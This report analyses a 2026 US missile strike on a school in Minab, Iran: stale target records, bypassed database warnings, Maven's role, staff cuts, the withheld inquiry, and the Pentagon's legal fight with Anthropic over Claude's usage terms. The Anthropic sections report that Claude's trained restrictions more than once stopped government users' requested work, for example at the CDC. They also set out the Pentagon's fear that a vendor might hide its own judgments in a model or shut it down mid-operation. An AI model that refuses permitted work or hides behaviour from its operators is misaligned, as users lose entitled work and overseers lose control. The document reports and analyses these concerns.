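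Staff reviewed the Minab building several times without updating the database. In a letter to Hegseth that he made public, Senator Tim Kaine of Virginia wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" (Kaine, 2026). He asked how analysts can formally report a concern about a target and what happens after they do. If the reviewers checked the record only against itself, each review gave it a more recent date without adding evidence.

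The New York Times, as relayed by The Decoder, reported that the images behind the strike were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. The fence had been visible since 2016, so those images should already have shown it, and their age alone doesn't explain why reviewers missed the school. Albergotti's sources say reviewers had little reason to doubt the record unless they compared newer images with older ones. That is plausible, because a fence inside a naval compound doesn't by itself suggest a school. Someone still had to make that comparison, and having newer images would not have guaranteed it.

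### The rush to produce targets

Senior Pentagon leaders pressed officers to supply targets quickly in the last phase before the war and for weeks after it began, according to a CNN report of 7 July that Xinhua, China's state news agency, summarised in detail. Central Command and the intelligence analysts could not update every target file in time. They started with missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that posed the most direct threat to US forces, and many lower-priority files had not been updated when the war began. Some of these, including the Minab file, relied on information that was a decade old.

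Both MIDB and MARS displayed warnings that users had to update the information on Iranian targets before using it. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes the warnings as part of the Pentagon's target-development platform. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings. Two of CNN's sources said the reason was "expediency", according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site.

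Updating the intelligence on launchers first was sensible, because a launcher can move and fire within the hour. Striking the sites that hadn't been updated on the same day is harder to defend, because a target that matters too little to check before the war can usually wait a few days until somebody checks it. The risk that boats and crews would leave the naval base once surprise was lost was a reason to hit the piers and barracks early, but a weak reason to hit every building that the old record placed inside the compound.

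There were still two chances to catch the mistake. Human reviewers normally check a planned target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and if something seems odd, they can ask for computer vision software to compare images from different dates. Albergotti's military experts did not know whether anyone had asked for such a comparison at Minab.

The other chance to catch the error was target vetting, an interagency review that doctrine now leaves partly to the commander's discretion. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it remains unclear whether it asked for formal vetting. Either the agencies vetted the compound and the procedure failed, or the commander never used it. These problems need different fixes, and the inquiry should be able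 to determine which happened.

### The missiles and the dead

The weapon was a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that the US Navy fires from ships and submarines. Eight munitions experts reviewed footage of a strike on a building near the school, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks, though President Trump suggested that Iran might have fired the missile.

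Teachers were already sending the children home because the war had begun, and many parents had half an hour or less to collect them. Airwars (2026), a British group that records civilian casualties, quotes a teacher who was in the yard at about 11:16 when the first missile hit the school steps. Just Security puts the strike earlier, between 10:00 and 10:45. The teacher's time fits better with the first posts on social media, which appeared shortly after 11:30.

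Accounts also differ on whether two or three missiles hit the school and how much time passed between them. A Red Crescent doctor said that after the first explosion the principal moved pupils into a prayer room and phoned their parents, and that the next missile hit that room. Just Security therefore raises the question of whether anyone reassessed the target between the strikes. But the teacher in the yard said the second missile came less than a minute after the first, and an 11-year-old survivor remembered only a few seconds between them. If they are right, nobody at headquarters had time to look at the first explosion before the second, and any useful check had to happen before launch.

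Reported death tolls range from 156 to about 200. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites an early Iranian figure of at least 175, while EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports a United Nations mission's count of 157.

| Who counted | Reported in | Total dead | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, in Cohen and colleagues | March | 182 | 168 |
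| Iranian authorities, in Human Rights Watch | March | At least 175 | No separate figure |
| Prosecutor of Minab County, in Airwars | April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Airwars | October | At least 157 | 123 |
| UN mission, in EconoTimes | October | 157 | No separate figure |

The later counts are more reliable. Airwars matched each of the 157 deaths it counted to a name. The prosecutor, Ebrahim Taheri, counted 156 after DNA tests had identified many of the bodies, and his total includes 26 teachers, seven parents and a six-month fetus. He also said the earlier figure of 168 had been the total number of dead. The figure of 182 therefore probably comes from mistaking that total for the number of children and adding 14 adults.

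The school had boys on the ground floor and girls on the floor above, although many reports call it a girls' school. The prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead pupils.

### Competing accounts of the cause

Within two weeks, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which probably reflected a common human error in wartime. On 18 March, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs for use in target lists, saying they had either missed public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database.

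CNN's sources in July shifted the blame to senior commanders. They said the analysts' record was wrong, but that the commanders approved the strikes even though the databases showed it might be wrong.

Bloomberg published its investigation in September, citing officials involved in the unreleased inquiry. According to Erfan's newsletter summary, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), those officials blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. A brief in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, *Bloomberg* (2026), lists the same causes except staff cuts. Erfan's headline overstates the role of AI, which is only one of the four causes in the summary.

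The first three causes Bloomberg gives are consistent with the earlier accounts. A record can be wrong because analysts missed something, stay wrong because too few people maintain it, and be used in a strike because a commander is in a hurry. A US official told Cohen that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps (*US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

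The accounts conflict over AI's role. EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, reports that Maven recommended the school site as a target. Albergotti's sources say the compound was a deliberate target, probably from one of the old lists, and that AI mostly helps with other kinds of targets. Both accounts could be true if Maven took the old entry from the database, ranked it with thousands of others and put it on a list of suggested strikes. An officer could fairly call that a recommendation, even though Maven would have added no evidence about the building.

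If an analyst had corrected the record in 2019, Central Command would almost certainly have removed the school from its list. If commanders had acted on the warnings in February, anyone who opened the December image would have seen people playing in the yard.

The effect of removing Maven is less certain. The United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, reportedly because of an outdated map, so a similar mistake can happen without a language model. But a slower system might have produced a shorter target list for the first day, and a low-priority compound in Minab might not have been on it. This is probably the strongest argument that AI contributed to the deaths, and it holds even if Maven made no error.

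Former officials said something similar in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek analysis from late November (O'Connor, 2026). They thought the systems largely worked as intended, but the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

Nothing published so far shows that Claude wrote or ranked anything in the Minab file.

### What staff expected Maven to catch

Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag inconsistent intelligence. Palantir reportedly replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data. This exchange is less well documented than the database warnings, but it matters because a reviewer who thinks the software checks for contradictions will take the absence of a flag as a sign that the intelligence is consistent.

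Later events suggest the staff's belief was mistaken. After the strike, engineers changed Maven so that it could reassess the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. They probably would not have needed to do so if the earlier version had done this well. The lack of formal training for Maven probably added to the problem.

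Palantir is right that it did not create the record, and neither the company nor its software had the authority to correct it. The head of Palantir's UK business similarly told reporters, in a story on MyJoyOnline, that militaries decide how they use targeting AI. But a customer can use a tool sensibly only if it knows what the tool doesn't do.

Where the alerts appeared also affects who is to blame. If officers saw them inside Maven, they got roughly the warning they had expected, and somebody overrode it. If the alerts stayed in MIDB and MARS while Maven displayed the same targets without them, the platform removed the warning before it reached the user, and Palantir and the government office that accepted the design share some of the blame. The published accounts do not settle this. An investigator with access to the system could probably settle it in an afternoon by opening the Minab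 file as it looked on 27 February.

### Who had the duty to check

Human Rights Watch points out that the laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. What is feasible depends on the time and resources available, so a pilot under fire has more latitude than planners choosing fixed buildings in advance. Just Security doubts that the Minab strike met this standard, since the target could not move and unclassified images showed that it had become a school.

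Several people shared the duty to check the intelligence. The DIA supplied the classification. Central Command's targeting officers turned it into coordinates without checking that it was current, although under US doctrine they should review all-source intelligence rather than just accept an inherited classification. A military lawyer also reviews targets, but from the same file. The commander who approved the target had the last opportunity to ask how old the information was.

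Palantir had no such legal duty, and nor did any AI developer. Their obligations come from contracts, which are mostly not public.

The strike may have involved oracle use, ordinary negligence or both, but the evidence for negligence is stronger. If CNN's sources are right, commanders knew the information needed checking but approved the strikes without checking it because that would have taken too long. They would have been at fault even if they had worked from a printed list.

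Oracle use is likely but unproven. Bloomberg's references to overreliance and to a recommendation, along with the staff's reported faith in automatic flags, suggest that someone took Maven's output as the answer. But officers may have taken the compound straight from the old target list and used Maven only to assign a missile to it, in which case they would have treated the database as the oracle. The effect on the school was the same, but a buyer who wants to prevent a repeat needs to know whether the staff trusted the software or the record too much.

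Just Security warns that if Maven carried over the old DIA labels without a layer of verification, it may have "laundered" the error into the strike package by making it look like confident analysis. A line in a database from the 1980s would normally look like something to double-check, but it looks already checked when it appears on a modern map with a rank and a suggested weapon beside it.

Criminal liability depends on what individuals knew. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, requires intent for this kind of war crime, and the United States is not a party to it. According to a Just Security analysis written when only the preliminary findings were available, command responsibility was also unlikely to apply without evidence that someone had specifically warned commanders about the misclassification. CNN's later report of a general alert that files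 on Iran were old provides some of that evidence, but such an alert is less specific than a warning that this building was a school. The 2019 note was specific, but by all accounts no commander saw it.

Just Security considers dereliction of duty under US military law a more realistic charge. It covers negligence, so a prosecutor would not need to show that anyone meant to hit a school. The UN mission went further and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes.

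### The civilian-harm staff

The Pentagon had set up a programme in 2022 to prevent mistakes of this kind. According to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), a ProPublica investigation, the programme called for deeper planning before an attack, including real-time maps of where civilians were, and the Trump administration ended it in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of noncombatants harmed over the following year.

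The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, the Pentagon's hub for civilian-harm work, shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, The Intercept (2026) reported in July. Officials said the nine could not investigate major incidents, including the Minab strike. In May the Pentagon's watchdog found that the department had not fully implemented any of the civilian-harm measures required of it (The Intercept, *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger*, 2026). Other oversight offices lost up to 90 per cent of their staff, according to The Daily Beast.

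The cuts are most relevant to the no-strike lists, which name protected buildings such as schools and hospitals. A former Pentagon official told TribLive, a Pennsylvania news site, that everyone knew the list was out of date and that work on updating it stopped after the cuts. A current list would have given Central Command a second record that contradicted the first. Central Command's spokesman denied reports that it had only one person assigned to civilian-harm work, but did not say how many it had.

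The cuts can't explain the whole failure. The fence was up by 2016 and the analyst's note dates from 2019, so the record was wrong for years when the Pentagon had more people to correct it, including the years of the 2022 programme. Shanahan, Project Maven's former head, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career while the military concentrated on counterterrorism. He could barely find people for such jobs in 2017. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Just before the number of targets jumped, the 2025 cuts removed people who might have caught an old mistake. At Minab, the military also bypassed the checking staff who remained.

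### The withheld inquiry

After a strike, the US military normally assesses the damage in three phases. At Minab, staff finished the first two within a week and found that the United States was responsible. In the third, DIA analysts usually review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Three sources told Cohen that nobody had ordered that phase by early July. Cohen called this unprecedented for a noteworthy strike.

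One of the sources attributed the delay to "damage control". A year earlier, a third-phase DIA assessment had contradicted President Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. A US official said instead that the first findings were so serious that the Pentagon wanted a general from outside Central Command to conduct an independent investigation in place of the third phase.

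The general submitted findings in April. Central Command then let only a handful of officers see the findings and interviews while its forces were still bombing Iran. Independence is a good reason to use an outside investigator, but it does not explain this restriction. Planners elsewhere had the same databases and could have used the findings immediately.

In July AP (2026) reported that there was still no final account after more than 120 days. Trump told Fox News that month that he didn't think there could be a conclusive report. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg story that senior Pentagon officials indicated in October that they would hold the report until after the midterm elections. The elections were on 3 November, and no official findings appear to have followed by early December.

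### What changed after the strike

Central Command has tightened its procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. It also uses more open-source intelligence, such as public maps and websites, to see what civilians are doing near a target. With Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office, it has made dozens of changes to the Maven software, The Yeshiva World reports. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target and help analysts judge whether a building's use is military or civilian.

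Whether the new function counts as an independent check depends on which sources it uses. Comparing the database entry with outside evidence, such as a public map or a recent image, would probably have exposed the error at Minab. Searching the military's own records for contradictions is less valuable, because several files may repeat the same original mistake. Such a search could still have helped at Minab if someone had connected the function to the tool that held the 2019 note.

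Maven still cannot correct the official databases. This restriction is sensible, because software should not rewrite the reference record on its own authority. But if Maven flags a school and an analyst removes it from that day's target list, the old entry stays in MIDB until its owner changes it, and another command may use it later. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that outdated intelligence could lead to another deadly mistake.

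### Would more AI have prevented it?

Albergotti argues that AI was unlikely to make this mistake. People missed information anyone could find online and changes in satellite images, while software can compare far more images and documents than a human staff can. He likens the reaction to Minab to the reaction to self-driving cars, where one terrible crash can turn the public against a technology that is safer on average. The Los Angeles Times reported that some targeting experts also want more automation. They suggest checking target lists against services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person.

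This is a good idea, and it would take little work. In an invented example, a command has 10,000 fixed targets, and 1 per cent of them, or 100, have become civilian. A program catches 90 of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 9,900, which is 495 sites. Analysts then have 585 files to examine instead of 10,000. At four hours a file, 20 analysts working 12-hour days would finish in about ten days instead of more than five months.

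Only about one in six or seven of the program's flags is correct, so hurried reviewers will learn to dismiss them. The program also misses ten civilian sites, and reviewers may check those less carefully than before because the software seems to have cleared them. The command still needs the 20 analysts and the ten days.

The main objection is that Central Command already had automatic warnings in February, and its commanders bypassed them. Someone defending more AI could reply that a commander learns very little from a general notice on thousands of old files, but would find it hard to ignore an alert reading "public maps show a school here". A specific alert would probably have saved the school if it had reached someone with the authority and time to act on it. But the 2019 note was also specific, and it failed because nobody had connected two systems, which could have been done without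 AI.

There is little public evidence that military AI has reduced civilian harm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation of early military AI in Somalia, found no such evidence and reports that civilian harm rose after the AI was introduced. The number and type of strikes can change at the same time, so the rise does not show that the software caused the deaths. According to 2024 Pentagon figures cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Those figures are old for this field, and they measure how well software recognises objects in images, which is a much harder task than finding a school on a public map.

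Albergotti's argument is therefore much stronger for AI that checks targets than for AI that supplies them. Central Command had plenty of AI that supplied targets in February. Software to compare old and new images also existed, but a reviewer usually had to notice something odd before asking for it. If the comparison had run on every fixed target by default, it would not have depended on a reviewer's suspicion, but a commander would still have had to be willing to wait for the result.

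## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the terms of use

On 27 February 2026, the day before missiles hit the school in Minab, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out, so US forces were still using Claude when the Iran war began, shortly before the Pentagon labelled it a national security risk. The dispute was over two restrictions in Claude's terms of use.

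Much of the negotiation became public because Anthropic sued. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

### The two prohibitions

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the one for ordinary customers, allowing users to analyse foreign intelligence, mount offensive cyber operations and carry out some kinds of intelligence collection. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and then awarded it the July 2025 contract.

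That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, another Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required "any lawful use" wording in all the department's AI contracts, as part of a new AI strategy.

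Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each prohibition. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. His main worry about surveillance was that AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that existing laws were not written to address. Claude might also collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei told the Pentagon that the limits were based on the company's knowledge of how its models fail, and that he was not second-guessing how the department ran its operations. He repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

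The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The disagreement was therefore mostly about who decides which uses are allowed. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the government's lawyers decide what is lawful, at least until a court disagrees. Anthropic wanted two limits that would apply regardless of what those lawyers concluded.

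Neither prohibition covers relying on a model's output without an independent check. If a commander approves a strike because Maven ranked the target highly, a person has still made the formal decision, so the strike probably doesn't count as autonomous warfare. The Pentagon's wording would allow this too, although the law of war would still require the commander to verify the target. Meeting either side's demands in full would not have required any additional checks at Minab.

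### From ultimatum to removal order

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a *supply chain risk*, a label that keeps a supplier out of sensitive government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic endangers national security and the second that national security depends on it.

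Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. Trump issued his order the next afternoon, and about an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on social media. Hegseth also barred every company that does business with the US military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon at about the same time.

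Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote a four-page memo on the risk afterwards, on Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. Pentagon rules assign this risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael said that reorganisations in 2025 had moved the job to his office, but he did not show that anyone had changed the rules. He was also the official negotiating with Anthropic. The Pentagon had evidently bypassed an independent check in purchasing, as it had in targeting.

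On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Anthropic about its latest draft of the contract: "I think we are very close here." The same day, Anthropic received the letter designating it a supply chain risk. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the whole department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by the start of September. (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later appeals ruling, dates this order to 6 March.) US forces kept using Claude in the war, and the bombing stopped in April, almost five months before the deadline.

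### What the Pentagon feared

Michael's most alarming claim was that Anthropic might disable Claude, or change its behaviour during an operation, if it thought the military had crossed a red line. The government produced no evidence that Anthropic could do this. The company hands a finished model to the Pentagon or a contractor and cannot then alter it or shut it down. Claude Gov includes a monitoring tool that scores the risk of each request, but the tool cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The two prohibitions were only promises in a contract. In a sworn statement on 17 March, Michael still warned of a shutdown during an operation, but in his next statement, a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates.

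The government's main argument was that Anthropic could in principle build its own "moral and policy judgments" into the next version of Claude without telling anyone, because nobody can fully inspect a language model. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version on realistic requests before approving it, and the Pentagon decides whether to install it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's model. The worry is still reasonable, since testing may miss a fault that appears only in rare conditions. It justifies careful testing of every vendor's updates, but it is a weak reason to exclude one vendor.

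The evidence that Claude might refuse a task is better. Developers train models to decline some requests, and a model keeps that training wherever it is used. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the appeals court found such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The case Lin discussed was at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version in 2025. Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix the problem.

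A refusal could do harm in the middle of a battle, but the officer can at least see it and ask an analyst instead, whereas a confident wrong answer gives the officer no such warning. Michael came closest to this problem when he wrote of "hidden biases", but he had a hostile vendor in mind rather than the ordinary mistakes of a model nobody had tried to corrupt.

The Pentagon's best argument was about who makes military decisions. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. No commander would want to make that call during a missile attack, and an elected government has a strong claim to make such decisions itself. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* to the uncertainty that arises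 when a vendor the military depends on "reserves control over lawful military uses".

Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to another Pentagon software supplier, had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Lin could not tell from the record whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job or that it should be used for it. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and there was no sign that the company had tried to stop it. If the executive was asking whether Claude was good enough for the task, the military needed to know.

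### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. One law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, applies to the Pentagon's national security systems, and that case went to Lin in San Francisco. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, 41 U.S.C. § 4713. Only the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges under it.

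On 26 March Lin suspended the designation challenged in her court, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply in wartime, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The final rulings came in August and September.

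| Question | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Which law? | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Must the supplier be hostile? | Yes | No |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term it saw as essential |
| Did Anthropic get fair notice? | No | Yes |
| What happened to the ban? | Designation, government-wide ban and contractor boycott all unlawful | Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain stands |

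Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin read this as covering covert acts such as planting malicious code, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She also found that Hegseth had skipped steps the law required, which were to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work. He had only asserted that none were available. One obvious measure was to stop buying Claude, which everyone agreed the Pentagon was free to do. The government replied that an ordinary cancellation would not keep Claude out of other contractors' products. That is a real gap, but Michael had not mentioned it in his memo, and Lin pointed out that ordinary procurement rules already restrict risky subcontractors.

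On free speech, the government argued that it would have judged the risk the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin rejected this because the restrictions had been in place for two years with no recorded supply chain concern. Officials had then announced the punishment a day after Amodei's public refusal, in posts that attacked the company's "arrogance" and ideology.

The D.C. Circuit's majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, read the 2018 law much more broadly. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by a trade group that filed a brief for Anthropic, sets out their reasoning. The law covers attempts to "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a system. Anthropic argued that every item implies bad intent. The majority read "manipulate" neutrally, as skilfully arranging, operating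 or controlling something, and said that what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*". On that reading, a supplier can pose a risk by openly limiting what its product will do.

Katsas wrote about the risk of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). He concluded that the president and the secretary must balance such risks, and that judges should defer to them on national security.

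Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She used the same methods of interpretation and the law's legislative history to conclude that it was aimed at "nefarious actors" who work by deception. She also objected that the majority's rule makes a contractor a supply chain risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction the department finds unreasonable. Whitford (2026) reported that she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" at the May hearing.

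The two rulings are compatible on the law, because they interpret statutes with different wording. Their findings about the same few days are much harder to reconcile, since Lin and the majority disagreed about why Hegseth acted and whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that it received one of the determinations on 19 March, 16 days after its date. Lin seems to have the stronger case on motive, given what Hegseth and Trump wrote at the time. The majority is more convincing when it says that a military may refuse a supplier whose terms it cannot accept, but Lin never denied that.

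Neither ruling cancels the other, because appeals from Lin's court go to a different appeals court, the Ninth Circuit. In practice, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its information systems and out of what contractors supply for them. Other agencies can use Claude, and defence contractors can do business with Anthropic outside that work. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, reported a week after Lin's ruling that the Pentagon was keeping its ban.

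On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, and no settlement appears to have followed. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

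The majority's rule could affect more than these two prohibitions. If a vendor refused to license its model for compiling target lists until someone had tested it on that task, the Pentagon could call the refusal an unreasonable restriction and apply the same label. That risk would discourage most vendors that want government work from insisting on testing.

### Removing an embedded model

*Vendor lock-in* is dependence on one supplier that makes replacement slow, costly or dangerous. The agencies' timelines for carrying out the orders to remove Claude give a rough measure of it. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles the government's civilian workforce, blocked Claude at once, and the Treasury had removed it within about a week. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days. *When the Court Said Orwellian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a government can order masks from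 another factory but cannot replace a company with deep access to classified operations in three days.

Much of the delay in replacing a model comes from the work built around it. Suppose an analyst has set up a Maven function that uses Claude to sort intercepted messages by urgency. An engineer might connect another company's model in an afternoon, but the new model will sort some messages differently, and staff who had learned Claude's typical mistakes will not know the new ones. Somebody has to rewrite the instructions, rerun the tests and retrain the users. A unit facing a deadline is more likely to skip the tests than the connection, because people would quickly notice if the model were not connected.

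Contractors had a similar problem. Their trade associations told Lin's court that members might have to "reengineer" their products to keep their Pentagon contracts. The Justice Department told the court that the § 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a national security system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a summary on the law firm Wiley's website. Code that Claude wrote can therefore stay in the Pentagon's systems after the model is removed.

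The government still needed Anthropic after the designation. By mid-April, according to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was deploying Anthropic's newer model, Mythos.

Still, the lock-in was temporary: the Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October, about seven months after Trump's order. That is quick for a large bureaucracy but very slow for a war whose bombing lasted 38 days. If Anthropic had wanted to hurt the war effort in March, the Pentagon would have had little to replace Claude with. Anthropic instead offered to help with the transition.

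### When the vendor leaves

In Microsoft's dispute with an Israeli intelligence unit, by contrast, the vendor withdrew. In August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli partners reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft, whose terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, opened a review. In September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

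Microsoft could do this because it ran the service on its own computers. Anthropic could not have done the same to the Pentagon because Claude was running on systems that Anthropic had no access to. Michael's fear that a vendor could shut off its AI was reasonable for some contracts but wrong about Anthropic's. A buyer can find out whether a vendor has that power by asking who controls the computers.

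The Israeli case also shows how little a vendor may know. Microsoft learned of the problem from journalists, and its review relied on business records because it did not look at the customer's data. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings elsewhere within days of the first article, well before Microsoft's announcement. Withdrawing service this late punishes the customer more than it restrains it, and does not undo decisions that officers have already made using the data.

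### From one vendor to eight

In May 2026 the Pentagon expanded from one AI vendor on its classified networks to eight. This was a sensible response to the risk that a vendor would withdraw. If each vendor had an independent 10 per cent chance of leaving in a given year, the chance of losing all eight would be one in 100 million, but the real figure would be much higher because a single court ruling or a fault at a shared cloud provider could affect several at once. A spare model also helps only if somebody has already connected and tested it for the job. Even so, the Pentagon is far less exposed to any one company than it was in February.

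The Pentagon also has less reason to accept any vendor's conditions, as Hegseth made clear when he told Amodei about the other companies. A single company can no longer dictate to an elected government, but if one vendor wanted its contract to require an analyst's check before anyone acted on a target list, the Pentagon could buy from one of the other seven.

Having more vendors does not make a given answer more reliable, because the commander still gets it from one model. Taking the majority answer from all eight models would help only partly, because it would not correct outdated records. In a hypothetical example, 10 per cent of the records in a target database are out of date, and each model reverses the meaning of one record in 20. A single model gives the wrong answer about 14 per cent of the time. If the eight models make their mistakes independently, a majority vote removes almost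 all the misreadings and reduces the error rate to about 10 per cent. The commander could get the same result by reading the record directly. Reducing the error rate further would require someone to observe the target itself.

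## The US rules for fielding new models within 30 days

In the January 2026 memo that required "any lawful use" wording in the Pentagon's AI contracts, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also told the Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with vendors for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release. He made this a primary criterion for future model purchases, which favours vendors that deliver quickly over those that ask for time to test.

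### The January strategy

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth signed the memo, the AI Acceleration Strategy of the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department). He described military AI as a race and wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means that a model does not fully behave as intended.

The office must set up a delivery schedule that makes it possible to field new models within 30 days, but the memo doesn't forbid it from holding back a bad one. The incentives still favour speed. Project leaders report their deployment speed to the deputy secretary every month, and future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and on its "mission impact", which Hegseth did not define. An officer who delays a model to test it will look slow in the monthly figures, which won't include the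 errors that the delay prevents.

Hegseth's list of "blockers" to eliminate includes test and evaluation, the formal trials before and after fielding that show whether a system works for its intended use. It also includes data sharing, contracting, hiring and authorisations to operate, the security approvals that software needs before it can run on a military network. He ordered a Barrier Removal Board to meet monthly, with the power to waive any requirement not set by statute and to pass other obstacles up to senior leaders. In a speech that Air University reported, he said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

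The board cannot waive requirements set by statute, including the operational tests that Congress requires for major weapon programmes. But a language model that the Pentagon licenses as software usually isn't a major weapon programme. The rules for testing it are mostly the department's own, so the board can probably waive them. The board still cannot waive the duty to verify a target, which comes from the law of war.

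Some waivers would do no harm, such as letting a headquarters skip the security paperwork for a model whose security another headquarters has already approved. Waiving a trial of the model's accuracy on target files could do a lot of harm, but both waivers would look the same in a list of removed barriers. The memo does not require the board to publish its waivers or to replace waived requirements with other checks.

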